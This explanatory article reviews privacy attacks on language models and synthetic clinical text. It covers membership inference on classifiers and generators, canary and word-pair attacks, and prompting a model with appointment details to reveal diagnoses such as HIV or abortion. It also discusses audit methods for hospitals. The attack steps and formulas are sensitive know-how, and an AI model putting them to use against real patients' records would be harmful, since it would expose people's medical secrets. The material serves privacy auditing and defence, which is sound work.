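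The attack uses only those probabilities. A classifier tends to be more confident about text it has trained on. For example, it might give heart failure a probability of 98% for a summary in its training data and 85% for a similar summary outside it. Sarkar and colleagues collected the 50 probabilities for summaries of both kinds, trained a second program to tell the two kinds apart, and tested that program on summaries it had not trained on.

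The attacker advantage was 0.47 and the AUC was 0.79 when the classifier's training data contained 8,066 summaries. The advantage is the share of members that the attack correctly flags as members minus the share of non-members that it wrongly flags as members. For example, an attack that flagged 70% of members and 23% of non-members would have an advantage of 0.47.

This was a worst-case test, because the attacking program learned from the classifier it was attacking and was told which notes had been in that classifier's training data. A real attacker would not have that information, and would have to train an imitation of the classifier on similar notes and hope that it behaved like the original.

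### The same attack on synthetic notes

For the synthetic version, two programs extracted key phrases from each real summary. GPT-3.5 then wrote "a description of a patient using 2250 words" that contained the phrases in their original order. The team trained the classifier on these synthetic notes, paired with the codes from the real summaries, and ran the attack again. The "members" were now the real summaries used to produce the synthetic notes, although the classifier had never processed those summaries.

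To save time and money, the team used only half the summaries. GPT-3.5 could handle only 4,097 tokens for the prompt and output combined, so the team limited each synthetic note to 3,000. The fair comparison therefore uses 4,033 real summaries of up to 3,000 tokens. The ranges cover two versions of GPT-3.5.

| Training text | Attacker advantage | Attack AUC | Coding F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,033 real summaries | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
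| Synthetic, 1,000 key phrases | 0.35 | 0.73–0.74 | 0.67–0.68 |
| Synthetic, 500 key phrases | 0.34 | 0.71–0.73 | 0.67 |
| Synthetic, 250 key phrases | 0.32–0.34 | 0.71–0.72 | 0.66 |

Replacing the real summaries with synthetic notes made the classifier slightly worse at coding and the attack slightly worse at finding members. The new wording protected patients less than Sarkar and colleagues had hoped. The attack was almost as successful even when GPT-3.5 had only 250 phrases to work from, which suggests that it relies mostly on the medical content. Each synthetic note still describes one patient's combination of problems, and the classifier learns to connect that combination with the patient's codes.

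Chuang and colleagues, whose team included Sarkar, had found no names in notes that language models wrote from key phrases. So notes generated this way can do very well in a search for names and still give usable evidence of whose records were used to generate them.

One important limit on what the result shows about a release of synthetic notes is that the attacker needs the target's original summary. Sarkar and colleagues suggest that someone might steal the summary of a person in the news, or that an acquaintance might come across one. Both could happen, but anyone who has the whole summary already knows most of what there is to know. Learning that the summary was among the source records tells them something new only if those records share a secret that the summary leaves out.

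The second limit is that the attack targets a classifier trained on the synthetic notes, not the notes themselves. A hospital that published only the notes would not be releasing this classifier, but if it also published the codes, an outsider could train one. Any trace the attack finds through the classifier must therefore already be in the notes and codes. The experiment does not show how well an outsider could find it without knowing the right answers for some of the records.

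### How many accusations would be right

An attacker who accuses someone of being a member wants to know how likely the accusation is to be right. That depends on the attack's error rates and also on how many of the people tested are members. If a share π of them are members, and the attack flags a share *T* of members and a share *F* of non-members, then

share of accusations that are right = π*T* / (π*T* + (1 − π)*F*).

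The attack that correctly flags 70% of members also wrongly flags 23% of non-members. If an attacker uses it to test 10,000 people, 100 of whom are members, it flags 70 members and 2,277 non-members, so only 3% of the people it flags are members.

The table compares it with a much more cautious attack, which flags only 5% of members but also only 0.1% of non-members. (The error rates in both columns are made up, since Sarkar and colleagues report only the advantage and the AUC.)

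| Members among the people tested | Flags 70% of members, 23% of others | Flags 5% of members, 0.1% of others |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% right | 98% right |
| 10% | 25% right | 85% right |
| 1% | 3% right | 34% right |
| 0.1% | 0.3% right | 5% right |

The few people the cautious attack flags have much more reason to worry, even though its advantage is only 0.049. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) therefore recommend reporting how many members an attack finds when it wrongly flags no more than about one non-member in a thousand. Most earlier attacks did poorly by that standard. Without such a figure for the attack on clinical notes, nobody can tell whether its 0.47 includes a few patients it could identify with confidence.

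Researchers usually test attacks on equal numbers of members and non-members, as in the first row. *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jayaraman, Wang and colleagues, 2020) argued for testing with fewer members. *Towards more accurate and useful data anonymity vulnerability measures* (Francis and Wagner, 2024) found that nearly all papers on these attacks still use an unrealistic proportion of members. In its example, the attack flags every member and wrongly flags 5% of non-members. About 95% of the people flagged are members if half the people tested are members, and about 17% if only 1% are.

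A higher proportion is sometimes realistic. If a hospital used most of its discharge summaries as source records, someone who holds one of them starts with a high probability that it was included. The vet's business partner starts somewhere in between. If about one summary in ten came from a patient in the alcohol programme, the first attack would raise his estimate from 10% to 25%. That is far from proof, but he might still act on it.

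Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, repeated a leading attack under conditions closer to real use. They trained the target models to reduce overfitting, where a model fits its training records much better than new ones. They also restricted the attacker to setting the cutoff from imitation models, and assumed that at most 10% of candidates were members. Under these conditions, the share of correct accusations often fell from nearly 100% to much lower levels. The sets of people flagged as vulnerable also changed a lot when the team retrained the model. The tests used pictures and shopping records, so the size of the drop may differ for clinical text.

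### The dispute over removing names

Vakili and Dalianis (2023), in *Using Membership Inference Attacks to Evaluate Privacy-Preserving Language Modeling Fails*, reached a different conclusion from a similar attack. They started with a BERT model that other researchers had trained on MIMIC-III notes containing invented names. They copied 236,114 sentences that contained names, changing only the names. The copy stood in for a hospital's original records, so the attacker had sentences with the "real" names, while the model had trained on the same sentences with false ones.

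The attack compares how well the clinical model and a model trained on published medical papers predict hidden words in a sentence. If the clinical model does much better, the attack classifies the sentence as part of that model's training data. The attack's AUC was 0.882 when the names matched the training data and 0.865 when they did not.

Vakili and Dalianis point out that the model in this test had no real names to memorise, and that the attack's results hardly reflected this gain in privacy. They conclude that such attacks may be a poor way to measure the benefit of replacing names. Sarkar and colleagues accept this but say that a membership attack was never meant to measure that benefit. They think the result shows that replacing names does not protect a note from membership inference. They also object that nobody would build a medical application from only the sentences that contain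 names.

The two teams' results agree, and together they show that replacing names stops a model from revealing a patient's name, but someone who has the patient's note can still test whether it was in the training data, because nearly all of the signal comes from the other words. A low count of names and a low attack score are therefore evidence about different harms, so a hospital can't use one in place of the other.

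The AUCs may be too high. The members were all sentences with names, while the non-members came from a general sample of notes, so the attack may have picked up differences between the two kinds of text. That should affect both scores about equally, so the comparison between them should still hold.

### Patients whom the average hides

All these scores are averages over many records, so a score close to chance could mean that everyone is fairly safe, or that most people are safe and a few are badly exposed. Knolle and colleagues designed an audit that distinguishes between these two cases.

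For each of seven medical datasets, they trained 200 models on random halves of the patients. Any one patient was therefore in the training data of about 100 models and missing from the other 100. For each record, the team compared how confident the two groups of models were about the correct answer. If μ₁ and σ₁ are the mean and standard deviation of the confidence with the record in training, and μ₀ and σ₀ are the same without it, the record's own AUC is

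AUC = Φ((μ₁ − μ₀) / √(σ₁² + σ₀²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. (The team first converts the probabilities to a scale that spreads out values near 0 and 1.)

Suppose the confidence has a standard deviation of 1 both with and without a patient's record in training. For a routine patient, the mean confidence might be 2.1 with her record and 2.0 without it, which gives an AUC of 0.53. For an unusual patient, the means might be 4.5 and 2.0, which gives an AUC of 0.96. In a group of 99 routine patients and one unusual one, the average AUC is still 0.53.

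The difference is large when members are rare. Suppose an attacker starts from a 1% chance that a patient is a member, and sets a separate cutoff for each patient that would flag her once in a thousand times if she were not a member. A flag would then be correct about 1.4% of the time for a routine patient and about 74% of the time for the unusual patient. The base-rate argument is reassuring for most patients, but much less so for the most distinctive ones.

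Knolle and colleagues found a small group of highly exposed patients in every dataset, even though the average attack scores were close to chance. The size of the group depended heavily on the model. In a collection of skin images, nobody had an AUC of 0.95 or more with the smallest model. With a much larger model that had first trained on 14 million ordinary pictures, about one in ten did. (The skin images had no patient identifiers, so the team counted each image as a separate patient.)

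In data from an emergency department, some patients still had high scores when the attacker knew only their age, sex, main complaints and vital signs rather than their full record. A relative or colleague could know some of those facts without seeing a medical note.

Small groups were often overrepresented among the most exposed records. In the top 1% of the emergency data, records from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes, were 126% more common than in the whole dataset, and records from Black patients were 31% more common. In a set of mammograms, images with findings suspicious of cancer were nearly 13 times as common in the top 1% as in the whole dataset, although the models were trained only to assess breast density.

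Group size explains part of this pattern, but a patient can also be unusual within a large group. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026), a study of chest X-ray models, cites earlier work in which medical models memorised rare and distinctive samples more readily than others.

 The vet would probably count as distinctive in any collection of notes.

Having several notes about one patient also helps the attacker. *Membership Inference Attack Susceptibility of Clinical Language Models* (2021) reports that language models trained on hospital notes leaked more when the attacker averaged the scores from all of a patient's notes. An audit that treats each note separately can therefore underestimate the risk to people with long medical histories.

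Knolle and colleagues tested models that make diagnoses and predictions from images, heart tracings and structured records. They did not test clinical notes or text generators. They expect the method to work on generative models, but applying it would mean training a couple of hundred of them, which few hospitals could afford.

### Random labels as a test of memorisation

*Synthetic EHR Generators Should Be Audited Like LLMs* proposes an audit that needs only one model. Before training, a random label, A or B, is added to the end of each patient's structured record as a canary. Nothing in the record predicts the label, so a model that has learned only general medical patterns will favour the right one half the time. If it regularly favours the right label for patients in the training data, it must have memorised something about them individually.

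The score for each patient is 2π − 1, where π is now the probability that the model gives to the correct label. The score is 1 if the model is certain and right, 0 if it gives both labels equal probability, and −1 if it is certain and wrong. In *Synthetic EHR Generators Should Be Audited Like LLMs*, the average was 0.969 for 1,000 training patients and −0.002 for 28,560 held-out patients. The model could also continue the training patients' records almost perfectly when given enough of the preceding record.

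These figures do not estimate the risk from a normally trained generator. The researchers had designed the model for about 230,000 patients but deliberately overfit it to those 1,000 to check that the test detects heavy memorisation. They have not yet shown that the test works on a normally trained model, or that patients with high label scores are the ones whose medical details leak.

Tonekaboni and colleagues tested a more ordinary model of structured records, trained on MIMIC-IV, and found no statistically significant sign of membership across 10,000 samples. They still recommend separate checks for patients over 85 and for those with a diagnosis that appears only once in the data, because leaked information would be easier to trace to these patients.

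They also warn against treating every correct guess as a leak. Their model predicted HIV for a patient with a very low count of a type of immune cell, which is a reasonable medical inference. It also predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of its continuations for a 48-year-old, given little more than a history of falls. That prediction is more suspicious, but it could still come from a general pattern, because people who drink heavily fall more often.

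### Attackers who know about an appointment

In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) dropped the assumption that the attacker has the patient's note. They trained Qwen3.5-9B, a language model anyone can download, on 378,035 notes about 26,948 patients of US family practices. The notes still contained names. The team then gave the model various facts about a patient, had it write a note, and checked whether the note revealed any of six sensitive diagnoses, including HIV, depression and a past abortion.

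They ran the same test on patients whose notes were not in the training data, matched by age, sex and number of notes. The last column of the table shows how much higher the AUC was for patients in the training data.

| What the attacker knows | Average AUC | Difference from matched patients |
|---|---|---|
| Age, sex, marital status, job and number of children | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| The same, plus name | 0.57 | 0.02 |
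| The same, plus name and some medications | 0.59 | 0.02 |
| Name, birth date, last visit, doctor and practice | 0.74 | 0.22 |

Prompting the model with general facts about a patient, even with her name, revealed almost nothing it had memorised. The details of an appointment revealed much more, probably because the training notes open with the same details. A family member who found an appointment reminder would have these details. With them, the AUC was 0.91 for abortion and 0.82 for HIV.

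When the model's output disclosed that a patient had had an abortion, the disclosure was correct 98% of the time, but about half the patients in that test had had one. If only 7.8% had, as in the training data, the same error rates would make about 80% of such disclosures correct, which is still high enough to do serious harm.

Simply counting copied passages would lead a hospital to overestimate the leak, because much of the copied text was harmless. Ronaghi and colleagues counted a token as memorised if it belonged to a run of at least 30 tokens that matched the patient's own notes. With the appointment details as the prompt, 36% of the memorised tokens were template text, such as standard lists of symptoms the patient did not have. About 45% of the copied passages also appeared in other patients' notes.

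This study gives hospitals a good reason to remove names and dates before training, since that would remove most of what made the last prompt effective. The researchers acknowledge that the study may overstate the risk for hospitals that already do this. The attacker also needs to be able to prompt the model, which a hospital can prevent by publishing only a fixed set of synthetic notes.

### Generators trained on more patients

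The strongest reassuring evidence comes from attacks on generated data rather than on a model. In *Generative clinical time series models trained on moderate amounts of patient data*, Zhumagambetov, Giesa and colleagues (2026) trained four generators on intensive-care records from MIMIC-IV that tracked nine measurements over time, such as heart rate, temperature and blood glucose. Some attackers saw only the synthetic data, and others also had real records from patients outside the training data.

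Several attacks worked when the generator had trained on a hundred or so samples, but none did better than chance once it had trained on more than 500. This makes sense because a generator with more examples has to learn what they have in common instead of staying close to each one. With the small training sets, records from other US hospitals helped the attackers about as much as records from the same hospital.

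The researchers conclude that synthetic clinical data can count as anonymous under conditions that a hospital can check. Their results support a narrower claim, because the EDPB requires protection for everyone in the data and the average scores they report can hide a few exposed patients.

Some of the attacks were also weak. The team ran them on the real training data instead of the synthetic data, which should have made members easy to find. Two of the attacks still failed on the time series once there were more than 250 samples, so their failure against synthetic data is weak evidence that the data is safe. The researchers describe the measured risk as a lower bound and expect the margin of safety to shrink as attacks improve.

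The threshold of 500 may not apply to clinical notes, because a discharge summary can hold many more distinctive details about a patient than nine measurements can. Sarkar and colleagues' attack on real summaries became stronger with more training data, and its advantage rose from 0.38 for 4,033 summaries to 0.47 for 8,066. The two results don't contradict each other, since this attack was on a classifier rather than a generator, but a hospital with ten thousand notes can't assume that having so many is enough to protect the vet.

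## Traces of source records in the word patterns of synthetic text

Sarkar and colleagues found traces of source records by attacking a classifier trained on synthetic notes. An attacker can also look for traces in the text itself. In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) tested attackers who, like anyone who downloads a published dataset, see only the synthetic text and cannot query the model that wrote it. The study used film reviews and news articles, not medical notes, so its figures do not measure how exposed a hospital's patients are. Synthetic notes could still carry such traces, because a language model learns from clinical notes in the same way as from reviews and articles.

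The attack relies on the fact that a model trained on a record becomes slightly more likely to use that record's combinations of words. If the vet's note was a source record, the model might write "both hands" or "riding school" a little more often, even in notes otherwise unrelated to her. As in other membership attacks, the attacker already has the record.

### Scoring a record by its word pairs

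The attack has four steps:

1. Count the words, and the pairs of neighbouring words, in the synthetic text.
2. Use the counts to estimate how likely each word of the target record is to follow the word before it, and multiply these probabilities together.
3. Repeat this with synthetic text from several reference models, half of them trained with the target record and half without it.
4. Divide the result of step 2 by the average result for the reference models.

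The probability in step 2 is

P(*wⱼ* | *wⱼ₋₁*) = (*C*(*wⱼ₋₁*, *wⱼ*) + 1) / (*C*(*wⱼ₋₁*) + *V*).

Here *C*(*wⱼ₋₁*, *wⱼ*) is how often the pair occurs in the synthetic text, *C*(*wⱼ₋₁*) is how often its first word occurs, and *V* is the number of different words in the text. Adding 1 to each pair's count, which is called smoothing, gives a small probability to pairs that never occur. Without it, a single missing pair would make the product zero.

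Step 4 corrects for how ordinary the record is, because a sentence like "The patient went home" would score well against any hospital's text, whether or not the model had trained on it.

For example, suppose the target record is just "burned both hands". In each body of text, "burned" and "both" occur 10 times each and there are 90 different words, so the denominator is always 10 + 90 = 100.

| Synthetic text | Count of "burned both" | Count of "both hands" | Probability of the record |
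|---|---|---|---|
| The release under attack | 4 | 5 | 0.05 × 0.06 = 0.0030 |
| Reference 1, trained with the record | 3 | 5 | 0.04 × 0.06 = 0.0024 |
| Reference 2, trained with the record | 4 | 4 | 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 |
| Reference 3, trained without it | 1 | 3 | 0.02 × 0.04 = 0.0008 |
| Reference 4, trained without it | 0 | 2 | 0.01 × 0.03 = 0.0003 |

The references average 0.0015, so the record's score is 0.0030 / 0.0015 = 2. The attacker guesses "member" if the score is above a chosen cutoff.

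Longer records give the attack a stronger signal, because small changes in the probabilities of word pairs multiply. If training made each of the 49 pairs of adjacent words in a 50-word record 2% more likely, the whole record would become 2.6 times as likely.

### Results on reviews and news

Meeus and colleagues trained Mistral-7B, a language model anyone can download, on 43,296 excerpts from film reviews and, separately, on 120,000 news articles. Each trained model then wrote as many texts as its original dataset contained. The researchers prepared 1,000 canaries for each test and added about half to the training data, repeating each one 12 to 16 times to make any effect easier to measure. The ordinary canaries were real reviews or articles. The unusual ones were passages a language model had written to be hard to predict.

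| Canaries | AUC when querying the model | AUC from synthetic text alone | Members found from synthetic text at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reviews | 0.91 | 0.74 | 10% |
| Odd, among reviews | 0.999 | 0.62 | 4% |
| Ordinary news | 0.99 | 0.68 | 5% |
| Odd, among news | 0.996 | 0.65 | 5% |

Keeping the model private clearly helps, but the synthetic text still contains information about which records were used to train it. Even so, few accusations that a particular record was in the training data would be reliable. With the 10% detection rate for ordinary reviews, about half the accusations would be right if one candidate in ten were a member, and only about one in ten if one candidate in a hundred were.

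A record that appears only once should be harder to detect. Meeus and colleagues estimate that a canary must be repeated 8 to 16 times as often to be as exposed through the synthetic text as through the model. Repetition is more common in medical notes than in film reviews because clinicians often paste a patient's history from one note into the next. The history of a patient with a long stay could therefore come closer to the level of repetition in this test.

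The attacker was also unusually well informed. The researchers trained the reference models using the rest of the private data, the same training procedure, and the prompts and settings that produced the synthetic text. A hospital has all of this and can run the attack as a worst-case audit of its own release. An outsider would have to use similar notes from elsewhere.

The word-pair attack also became stronger when the model generated more synthetic text from the same training data. A hospital that releases a hundred thousand synthetic notes based on ten thousand source records therefore probably gives an attacker more evidence about those records than one that releases only ten thousand notes.

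### Shifts too small for a string search

A decent identifier scan would catch some leaks. *Privacy-Preserving Generation of Clinical Narratives from Medical Terminologies* (2025), for example, describes a test in which researchers planted five canaries containing details such as names, addresses and birth dates in a set of clinical notes, 100 times each. Three of the five appeared in the synthetic notes.

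The leak that Meeus and colleagues measured is much harder to see. They took 50-word canaries, each beginning with 30 words from a real review, and counted how many of the canaries' word sequences appeared anywhere in the synthetic reviews. The table gives the average per canary.

| Length of sequence | Sequences in a canary | Reappeared, canary in training | Reappeared, canary not in training |
|---|---|---|---|
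| 1 word | 50 | 46.0 | 45.1 |
| 2 words | 49 | 29.6 | 28.0 |
| 4 words | 47 | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| 8 words | 43 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Almost no eight-word sequence from a canary reappeared in the synthetic text, whether or not the model had trained on that canary. Many shorter sequences did, but nearly as many came from canaries the model had never seen, because reviewers use many of the same phrases. The signal must therefore lie mostly in slight shifts in which words occur together. Neither an identifier scan nor a search for copied passages would detect these shifts, because they involve no names, numbers or copied passages.

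One of the researchers' examples is a review that mentions the film *The Sum of All Fears*. The longest string the review shared with the synthetic text was the film's title, which models that had never trained on the review also produced. But the review's word pairs had a typical probability of about 1 in 2,400 in text from the two reference models that had trained on it, compared with between 1 in 3,000 and 1 in 3,900 in text from the two that had not.

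A search for copied strings could have found some canaries. For example, the one that the attack flagged most confidently contained "Embed from Getty Images" twice in a row, and the model had reproduced the repetition.

Checking for close matches is also a weak test for these shifts. Meeus and colleagues tried an attack that compares each canary's meaning with that of the 25 most similar synthetic texts. Its AUC was 0.59 for ordinary reviews and 0.57 for ordinary news, but 0.53 and 0.51 for the odd canaries. A closest-match audit like the one in *Synthetic Longitudinal Case Notes for Human Services*, with its alarm level of 0.55, would have passed the odd canaries, even though the word-pair attack scored 0.62 and 0.65 on them. The case notes may contain no such traces, because the model that wrote them was prompted with examples, not trained on them, but a low closest-match score can't establish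 that.

### Why odd records leave fainter traces

The attack on the models had near-perfect scores for the odd canaries, which shows that the models had memorised them almost perfectly. Yet these canaries were harder to detect in the synthetic text than ordinary ones. When Meeus and colleagues made the canaries odder still, the attack on the model kept improving, but the performance of the attack on the text fell towards chance as the canaries became more like random strings of words.

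This follows from how a model writes. It starts from a prompt, such as a request for a positive review, and continues with words that are likely at each point. A memorised passage can influence the output only if the model reaches a point where that passage is a plausible continuation. The model will hardly ever start a film review with gibberish, so it rarely goes on to complete the gibberish it has memorised.

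Meeus and colleagues therefore designed canaries that start like ordinary text and then turn strange. Among reviews, canaries with an ordinary 30-word opening were detected with an AUC of 0.76, compared with 0.67 for equally unpredictable canaries without that opening and 0.74 for fully ordinary canaries. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a practical guide to private synthetic data, describes this design as a remedy for the weakness of very odd canaries. The gain is modest, and at a 1% false positive rate the fully ordinary canaries were still the easiest to detect.

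Patients with rare conditions may still be at risk, because a rare clinical case resembles the mixed canary much more than it resembles a random string. The vet's note could open with a woman in her fifties who has burns to both hands, as many notes from a burns unit might, and mention the horses only later. A model writing an ordinary burns note could easily produce a similar opening, and her story would then be a plausible continuation.

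Prompting by diagnosis could make this worse. If only three patients in the source records have a certain disease, prompting the model with that disease's code amounts to requesting text like those three patients' records. The film-review test showed a mild version of this effect, with the AUC from synthetic text rising from 0.62 to 0.68 when the odd canaries had their own category label.

A better attack can also find traces that a comparison of word pairs misses. In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) planted canaries in emails from Enron, a bankrupt US energy company. They trained Google's Gemma 3 model on these emails and then used it to generate 100,000 synthetic ones. The attacker trains a second copy of the original Gemma 3 on the synthetic emails and measures how much this raises the probability the model assigns to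 each canary. The attack needs a lot of computing power, but no reference models and no private data other than the target record.

The table shows the share of members each attack identified at a 1% false positive rate when each canary appeared ten times in the training data. Random guessing would identify 1% of them.

| Canary | Word pairs, no reference models | Second language model |
|---|---|---|
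| Real emails | 1.4% | 12% |
| Invented emails that turn into nonsense | 1.5% | 33% |
| Random strings | 1.3% | 2% |

Without reference models, the word-pair attack barely beat guessing. The attack using the second language model found many more members, and it did best on the emails that start normally and become strange. Only the random strings were close to safe. When canaries appeared three times instead of ten, the stronger attack found no more than 3% of any type tested, so repetition greatly affects detection here too. A rare case in a hospital's records may therefore leave a faint trace in word pairs but be much easier to detect with a stronger attack.

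### The attack on discharge summaries

Sun, Schlegel and colleagues (2026), in *Subgroup Membership Inference Audits of Differentially Private Synthetic Text*, ran the attack from *The Canary's Echo* on clinical notes. They used 604 hospital discharge summaries, averaging about 1,100 words and labeled for obesity and 15 related conditions. They trained a small version of Meta's Llama model on some of these summaries and had it write synthetic ones, repeating the process 100 times for each test. The targets were real summaries that each appeared in the training data at most once.

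The team tested two kinds of unusual patient. "Outliers" had summaries whose text differed most from the rest, and "rare-label" patients had at least eight of the labelled conditions. The table shows results without differential privacy. The middle column gives the best result from four versions of the earlier attack, two based on word patterns and two on similarity. The last column gives the best result from the 32 measures that Sun and colleagues tried.

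| Target summaries | AUC, attack from *The Canary's Echo* | AUC, best measure |
|---|---|---|
| Outliers | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Rare-label | 0.68 | 0.77 |

The attack also works on clinical text, and it can succeed on a record that appears only once. For the rare-label group, the best measure identified 28% of members while wrongly flagging at most 5% of non-members. But that attacker could also run the hospital's generator on other data. An attacker with only the synthetic summaries reached an AUC of 0.62.

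Outliers were harder to detect than randomly chosen patients, by 0.04 to 0.06 in AUC, while patients with rare labels were easier, by about 0.03. This fits the explanation for odd canaries. A patient with eight common conditions has an unusual record made of ordinary phrases, and a model can reproduce those phrases without writing anything strange.

These differences are small, and the evidence is limited because each score rests on about 50 members and the team chose the best measure after seeing the results. With so few members, the best of 32 useless measures could reach an AUC of about 0.6 by luck. This makes the 0.61 for outliers weak evidence, but the 0.77 is hard to explain by luck. A generator trained on a few hundred notes may also produce text closer to each of them than one trained on ten thousand.

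Sun and colleagues found that a record's length, oddness, similarity to other records, rare phrases, and density of names and numbers did not reliably predict how exposed it was across their medical, financial and legal datasets. Records exposed by one generator were also not consistently exposed by another. The groups were too small to reveal anything but strong relationships, so weaker warning signs may exist. For now, a hospital could not rely on these traits to find and remove exposed records in advance, and would have to test each release with either canaries or an audit that uses held-out records.

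### Writing style

Writing style is another implicit feature that can remain after every listed identifier is removed. Ma, Squicciarini and Rajtmajer (2026), in *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification*, studied posts about poverty and financial hardship by 250 Reddit users. Their system summarises each post and asks a language model to write new versions from the summary. It then selects versions that make each author's posts look less like one another and more like other people's.

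The attacker receives a group of posts by one author and looks for a second group by the same person among the 250 candidates. The table shows how often the right author was among the attacker's top eight choices. Random guessing would succeed 3% of the time.

| Posts in each group | Original posts | Synthetic posts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% | 4% |
| 4 | 98% | 12% |
| 8 | 100% | 32% |
| 16 | 100% | 61% |

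A single synthetic post revealed almost nothing, but sixteen together could often be traced to the same account. Testing one text at a time would miss this. The results for blog posts were similar, with 2% for one post and 61% for sixteen.

Style may not explain all of these matches, because the system deliberately preserves meaning. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that topics, events and preferences can remain in the synthetic text, so someone who writes sixteen posts about the same eviction is recognisable in any style. The attack also matches synthetic posts with other synthetic posts, which does not by itself reveal a name. In a separate test with 500 journalists, the attacker tried to match synthetic tweets with the same people's real news articles, or synthetic articles with their real tweets. The attacker's top eight candidates included the right journalist only 5% to 8% of the time,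 compared with 1.6% for guessing.

A clinical note is usually written in the clinician's style, not the patient's. A hospital patient's notes may have a dozen authors, and each author writes about hundreds of patients, so a similar attack on clinical text would tend to group notes by doctor. That could still narrow the search for a patient. If the valley has only one doctor, and that doctor's phrasing is recognisable, a note about a vet with burned hands can be traced to the valley even if it never names the place.

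Patients face a more direct risk when the source records contain their own writing, such as messages to a clinic or therapy diaries. If a hospital rewrites these texts one by one and keeps each patient's texts together, an attacker would have the kind of groups of texts that Ma and colleagues tested.

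## Separating real leaks from coincidence with held-out records

An identifier scan misses many leaks, but it can also raise false alarms. A model that invents phone numbers and record numbers will sometimes produce one that belongs to a real patient. Suppose a hospital uses six-digit record numbers and has 10,000 source patients. A random six-digit number has a 1% chance of belonging to one of them. If the model puts a random number in each of 10,000 synthetic notes, about 100 notes will contain a source patient's real number, although nothing has leaked.

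Counting every string in the right format as a leak overstates the problem much more. Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026), in *On the Privacy of LLMs*, looked for contact details in text from models trained partly on Enron's emails. One model produced 1,632 strings per run that looked like email addresses, but only 27 of them were in its training data. Of 939 phone numbers, 15 were real. In *Private Seeds, Public LLMs* (2026), a detector found PII in 0.5% to 1.2% of the synthetic texts, but the paper treats that rate as a measure of how often a model writes sensitive-looking text, not of how often it leaks.

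Checking each hit against the source records removes most of the invented strings, but it keeps the 100 that match a record by chance. *SynthTextEval* (2025), a toolkit for testing synthetic text, divides the number of training-data entities (such as names) that reappear in the output by the total number in the training data, without adjusting for chance matches.

### Adding a control group

Amin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Phantoms and Disclosures*, measure the coincidence rate directly. The team, mostly at Google, uses a procedure much like a controlled trial:

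1. Toss a coin for each person in the data, and put all of that person's records in either a training half or a held-out half.
2. Generate synthetic text from the training half only.
3. List the rare features of the whole dataset, such as phone numbers that only one person has.
4. Count how many rare features from each half appear in the synthetic text.

A match between the synthetic text and a held-out record can't come from training on that record. Amin and colleagues call such a match a phantom disclosure. Coincidence should produce about as many matches with the training half of the records as with the held-out half, so a large surplus in the training half is evidence of a leak.

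Phantoms have several possible causes. The model may have learned a general pattern from the hospital's data, such as the local area code, or learned the format of phone numbers in earlier training. Its earlier training data may also have included a held-out patient's details from the web. The auditor doesn't need to know which cause applies, because each should affect both halves about equally.

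A hospital has to choose at random which patients to hold out, not which notes. If the audit treated each note as a separate person, a passage that a clinician had pasted from one of a patient's notes into another would appear to belong to more than one person. The audit would then not count the passage as rare and would ignore it. This would affect a lot of text. Ronaghi and colleagues found that, of the passages their model had memorised that were both clinically revealing and unique to one patient, 37.5% appeared in more than one of that patient's notes.

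### Numbers, passages and meaning

The audit can count any feature the auditor can define. Amin and colleagues use three kinds, shown here with invented examples from the vet's record.

| Kind of leak | What counts as rare | What might appear in a synthetic note |
|---|---|---|
| PII | A string that a PII detector flags and only one person has | Her mobile number |
| Copied passage | A run of 11 to 20 words that only one person's records contain | "she went back in for the horses and burned both her hands" |
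| Preserved meaning | A record among the 5% least similar to the others | "Animal doctor hurt saving ponies from a blaze. Widowed, drinks nightly, hides it from her children" |

An identifier scan looks only for names and other identifiers. To detect synthetic text that resembles a real record in meaning, software turns each record into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning. It then measures how close each unusual record is to the most similar synthetic text.

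### Coincidences in the finance records

The study's best-known figure comes from an experiment with 55,940 fictitious financial documents, such as bank statements and insurance claims. The team trained a small version of Google's Gemma on half of them and had it write 100,000 new ones. The output contained 763 pieces of PII that each belonged to a single record, of which 492 came from the training half and 271 from the held-out half.

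Amin and colleagues conclude that more than 35% of the matches were phantoms. The share due to chance is probably about twice that, because the training half should also have had about 271 chance matches. That leaves roughly 221 real leaks among the 763 matches. An auditor who compared the output only with the training records would have seen 492 apparent leaks, more than half of them coincidences.

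The rate could be quite different for hospital records, because software wrote the finance documents and one model may easily produce the same names that another invented. Even within the study, the rate varied greatly with the data and the method. The team also asked Gemini, Google's larger model, to rewrite records one at a time without PII or exact sentences. The table shows results for both methods, including one for Panorama+, a set of 9,674 invented personal profiles. The last column gives the result of a statistical test with a 5% false-alarm rate.

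| Data and method | Feature | Training half | Held-out half | Evidence of a leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance, trained model | PII | 492 | 271 | Yes |
| Panorama+, trained model | PII | 356 | 230 | Yes |
| Finance, rewritten | PII | 17 | 14 | No |
| LinkedIn job adverts, rewritten | PII | 116 | 5 | Yes |
| LinkedIn job adverts, rewritten | Copied passages | 4,492 | 3,753 | No |
| Finance, rewritten | Copied passages | 26,602 | 1,676 | Yes |
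| *New York Times* reader comments, rewritten | Copied passages | 1,358 | 10 | No |

For the rewritten job adverts, nearly all the PII matches were real leaks, although Gemini had been instructed to leave PII out. The result in the last row is correct, even though 1,358 matches against 10 seems overwhelming. It follows from how the test treats several matches from the same person.

### Working the test by hand

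The test asks whether the training half has more matches than coin tosses would plausibly give it. It finds evidence of a leak if the number of training matches reaches

*ℓp* + √(½ × Σ*dᵢ*² × ln(1/α)).

Here *ℓ* is the total number of matches, *dᵢ* is the number from person *i*, *p* is the chance that a person goes into the training half, and α is the accepted rate of false alarms, usually 0.05.

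Suppose a hospital finds 100 rare features in its synthetic notes, 70 from the training half and 30 from the held-out half. If each comes from a different patient, Σ*dᵢ*² is 100 and the threshold is 50 + 12.2 = 62.2. The 70 training matches exceed the threshold, so luck is unlikely to explain them.

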